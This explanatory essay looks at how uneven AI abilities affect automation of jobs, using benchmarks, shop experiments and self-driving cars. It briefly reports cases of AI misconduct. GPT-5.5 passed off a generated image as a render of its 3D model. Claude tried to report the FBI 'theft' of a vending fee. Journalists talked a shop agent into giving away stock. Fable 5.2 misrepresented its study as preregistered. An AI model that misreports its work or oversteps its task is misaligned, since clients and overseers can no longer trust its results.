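*Q* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Each *q* is the quality of one task, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), and *Q* is the quality of the finished work. Errors compound on long tasks in the same way. The table uses invented numbers for a job with ten tasks. The person scores 0.95 on every task, while the AI scores 0.99 on nine of them and has a weak spot on the tenth.

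| Who does the work | Quality of the tenth task | Quality of the finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| AI alone | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| AI does nine tasks, person does the tenth | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Improved AI alone | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Measured by number of tasks, AI could do 90% of this job, but the original AI working alone is less than a third as good as the person. Together they do better than either could alone, and the person's one remaining task matters a great deal. The firm still gets better work by keeping the person as the AI's score on that task rises from 0.20 to 0.94, but no longer does at 0.96. Employment in such a job might hold steady for years and then fall quickly, though a firm that considered wages would probably switch to AI alone earlier and accept slightly worse work for much less money.

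The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply Kremer's model to AI in a working paper, *O-Ring Automation*. They add that workers who hand over some tasks can spend more time on the rest and do them better, so wages may rise while automation is only partial. They conclude that when a job's tasks depend on one another, estimates that add up the tasks one by one exaggerate how many workers AI will displace.

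Morris and colleagues make a similar suggestion without the mathematics. They suggest that very jagged systems will tend to complement workers, because people keep an advantage wherever the AI is weak. A smoother system might have little effect on employment until it became cheaper than people for the same quality, and then replace them wholesale. Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and a model's overall jaggedness index would be a poor way to test it, because the index includes weaknesses that don't matter for a given job. Being unable to read clocks, for example, doesn't make a model worse at bookkeeping. To account for this, Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's strengths and weaknesses with the lists of skills that governments keep for each occupation.

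The O-ring model also makes weak spots look more decisive than they are in many jobs. A market report with one ugly chart is still worth reading, and a colleague can redraw the chart. Firms can also redesign the work to remove the difficult task. A vending machine can't advise customers, for example, but people don't need advice to buy a can of drink.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

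The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a professional standard. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from freelancers on the website Upwork. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $633. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of the evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

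In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The later figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in summer 2026, and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
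| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Some of the early improvement came from better test conditions. The 2025 agents had a budget of $30 per project. By the summer, Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, a computer with over 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts. The set-up probably explains less of the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, since Anthropic reports the two side by side.

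A model could match these professionals without scoring anywhere near 100%, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean it is 41.3% of the way to human level. If two equally good freelancers did the same project, each would produce work at least as good as the other's in at least half of all cases. The freelancers were also a selected group, because the makers started with 550 projects and removed those that fell short on quality or completeness. An average freelancer might score lower.

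The remaining projects now fail in different ways. For the 2025 agents, 45.6% of failures involved amateurish work, and 35.7% involved unfinished work, such as a video that stopped too early. Another 17.6% involved corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% involved inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one drawing to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way.

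By the summer of 2026, some failures had become harder to see. One client wanted a design for an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's pictures looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. On an architectural project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The picture should have shown the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures.

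An AI judge would probably have wrongly accepted the bathroom picture. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall success rate for earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate. The judge then estimated that GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 17.9% of projects, while the human evaluators had accepted 6.3%. Judging a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right program and inspecting it, and AI systems are still poor at using such programs. A firm that replaced both its designer and the designer's manager with AI could therefore get bad work that the AI manager reviews favourably.

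The models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took freelancers longer, unlike on METR's software tasks. Current models can't transcribe music well, even though a professional can sometimes do it quickly. But they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. So a time horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to which freelance work is safe from AI.

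### When is an unreliable worker worth hiring?

A client could let AI try each project first and hire a freelancer only if it failed. Suppose an AI attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v*, a freelancer costs *H* and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. The client then pays *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*H* on average, which is less than *H* when

*p* > (*a* + *v*) / *H*.

If an attempt costs $150 and checking is free, a client whose projects cost $633 each saves money by using AI once its success rate passes 24%. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 don't reach that rate, but Fable 5.2 would save the client about 18%. If checking costs $50, the required rate rises to 32% and the saving from Fable 5.2 falls to about 10%. At the median project price of $200, AI would have to succeed 75% of the time even if checking were free.

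These figures are only a rough guide. The $150 was a spending limit for Fable 5, so many attempts cost less, and the calculation assumes that the AI does as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. But the figures show that an AI that usually fails can still take some work from people, as long as someone can recognise the failures cheaply.

The projects also cover only part of a freelancer's job. The index leaves out work that involves dealing directly with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take months to judge. For the projects it includes, someone else had already found the client and written the brief.

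### Code that works and still fails review

AI has progressed further in programming than in any other paid work, but passing a programming test doesn't mean an AI can do the job. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of software projects reviewed changes that AI agents had written in 2024 and 2025. All the changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. METR doesn't treat the rejections as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do, because the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after comments.

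FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure what the maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers chose tasks from their own projects and wrote down what a change would need before they accepted it. A change that misses any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score is based on all the requirements it meets, including matters of style.

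In one task, a maintainer wanted every warning message in a program to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the screen, as before. The program behaves correctly because the function currently prints to the screen too. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will reach the file. The change failed because sending every warning through the function was an essential requirement.

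Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter requirements, many of which the instructions don't state. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the program when a neighbouring part has it too, and a thorough programmer would fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, at the release in October, and Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November.

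The share of Fable 5.2's changes that maintainers would accept could differ from its score of 49.1%. A change that meets every essential requirement can still lose points for style, so the share that passes must be at least as high as the score. For example, if 60% of its changes passed and those averaged 82%, the score would be about 49%. However, AI models grade some of the requirements, so the score could also be too high. Cognition has an interest in making AI look capable because it sells a coding agent, Devin, but it says that software engineering by AI "remains far from solved".

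The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. An employee who met only two-thirds of the requirements would need somebody to find and finish the rest. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for an employee.

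Epoch's tasks, like those in most jobs, require the worker to find out the background first. Sensible assumptions often matter at this stage, such as that a client who reports one bug would also like a nearly identical one fixed.

### Models in charge of a small business

Running a shop combines many easy tasks, and mistakes in one affect the others. In early 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs tested AI models on Vending-Bench, a simulation of a vending machine business. Each model started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email and set prices. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it.

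Some runs went much worse than the average. Claude's worst run ended with less than it had started with. In another, Claude decided that the business had closed, noticed that the daily fee was still leaving its account and tried to report this to the FBI as theft. All the models had runs that failed after a small misunderstanding, such as believing that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and they seldom recovered.

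Anthropic's staff shop, where Claude promised to appear in a navy blazer, moved the experiment into the real world that spring. Within about a month the value of the business fell from about $1,000 to below $800. Anthropic and Andon Labs then gave newer models better records of stock and costs, and made them check prices and delivery times before promising anything to customers. By the end of 2025 the shop was making money in most weeks. An AI "chief executive" meant to impose discipline helped much less than these checks did.

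Then journalists at the Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in their newsroom and talked it into giving away nearly all its stock, including a games console. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Ordinary customers would probably have done less damage, but a real business has to deal with dishonest people too. As with the Go program that amateurs learned to beat, a weakness does much more harm once someone gains from finding it.

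In 2026 a model managed the Stockholm café that bought eggs it couldn't cook. These trials differ too much to show a trend, but they suggest that simple procedures and good records can prevent many silly mistakes. They also show that a model can be profitable on average and still need someone to step in when it goes wrong.

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. He describes the result in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before local governments asked for bids. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, and estimated the newsletter's chance of success at 20% to 40%.

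Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped at a demonstration because he feared the business would charge customers for something poor. The plan took for granted systems that did not yet exist. Mollick suspected that a few hours of human work a week could make up for the missing systems, which would make Fable a very useful partner but not yet a replacement for the owner.

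### Mistakes the model does not notice

Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI", meaning that it almost matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, but still falls well behind in important parts of many of them. He thinks simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem. The gaps he found had more to do with taste and judgement.

For example, he asked Fable to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's famously demanding 1941 literature course and make it fun. The first version was accurate but dull, with 15 weeks of web pages and tests. When Mollick complained, Fable produced a childish game about ringing bells. Its confident explanations of the rhythm and wording of poems also didn't take into account what Auden had written about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but found none of them on its own. Mollick isn't sure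 how much of this was a weakness in the model and how much was his own failure to say what he wanted.

Mollick also asked Fable for original economic research. Fable found that when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, with no matching rise in several later signs of business activity. Mollick thought the design was clever and better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the paper ran to 182 pages because Fable added an analysis in reply to every criticism from its reviewing agents and never cut anything.

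The paper had one fault more serious than poor taste. Mollick had told Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to the hypothesis and methods before seeing the results, so that researchers can't adjust them to fit. Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. A reader who trusted the word "preregistered" would have been too confident in the findings. No person, including Mollick, has checked the results in full.

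These are one person's impressions of a handful of tasks, but they agree with the evidence from the ring and the warning messages. As the obvious blunders disappear, finding the remaining mistakes takes more skill. A lay person could see that a model shouldn't send customers to an invented address, but it takes a jeweller to see that the ring's prongs are crude. This favours experienced workers who can judge the result, at least for now. It is worse for beginners, because the model can often match their work, and they used to learn judgement by doing that work.

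### How far does the comparison with self-driving cars hold?

Engineers have spent years removing rare, odd errors from self-driving cars. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. The cars could already handle ordinary traffic, but Waymo, which grew out of the project, did not offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, and then only around Phoenix, Arizona.

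Unusual situations were a large part of the difficulty. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an odd angle, because the car's software wrongly predicted how the truck would move. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same truck. A human driver might have made the first mistake, but a second driver would be unlikely to repeat it minutes later. Cars that run the same software can share a weakness, as language models do.

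The errors did become rare. Researchers mostly from Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven by its driverless cars, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, though it publishes its crash data for others to examine. The distance was still too short to compare deaths, because the US averages roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean fewer than one death over the distance studied.

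The cars continued to fail in odd ways after they had become safer than human drivers by these measures. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road to wait for remote staff to confirm what they should do. So a machine can take over a job while still making basic mistakes, provided it makes few enough dangerous ones.

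Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving at Tesla for five years, thinks the rest of AI will become reliable just as slowly as self-driving cars have. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. He had a flawless ride in a Waymo car around 2014, years before the company could sell rides to the public. On this view, Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on freelance projects means that the work of making AI reliable has barely begun.

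Patel suggested that language models have a head start because they already have some of the common sense that early self-driving cars lacked. Karpathy was not convinced that they have enough of it. A stronger reason to expect AI to take over office work faster than driving is that most office work doesn't need to be as reliable, since a client can send back a bad logo but nobody can undo a collision. Companies can also copy a model to a million customers without building any cars.

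The comparison with driving therefore fits some jobs much better than others. It fits payroll, medical prescriptions and the software that runs a bank, where one unnoticed mistake can do great harm. It fits illustration and market research less well, because clients can look at the result before they use it. Driving was also easier to judge, because governments count crashes and Waymo's record could be compared with that of human drivers. Hardly anyone keeps comparable figures for bookkeepers or designers, and without them an employer can't tell when a model has started to make fewer serious mistakes than people do.
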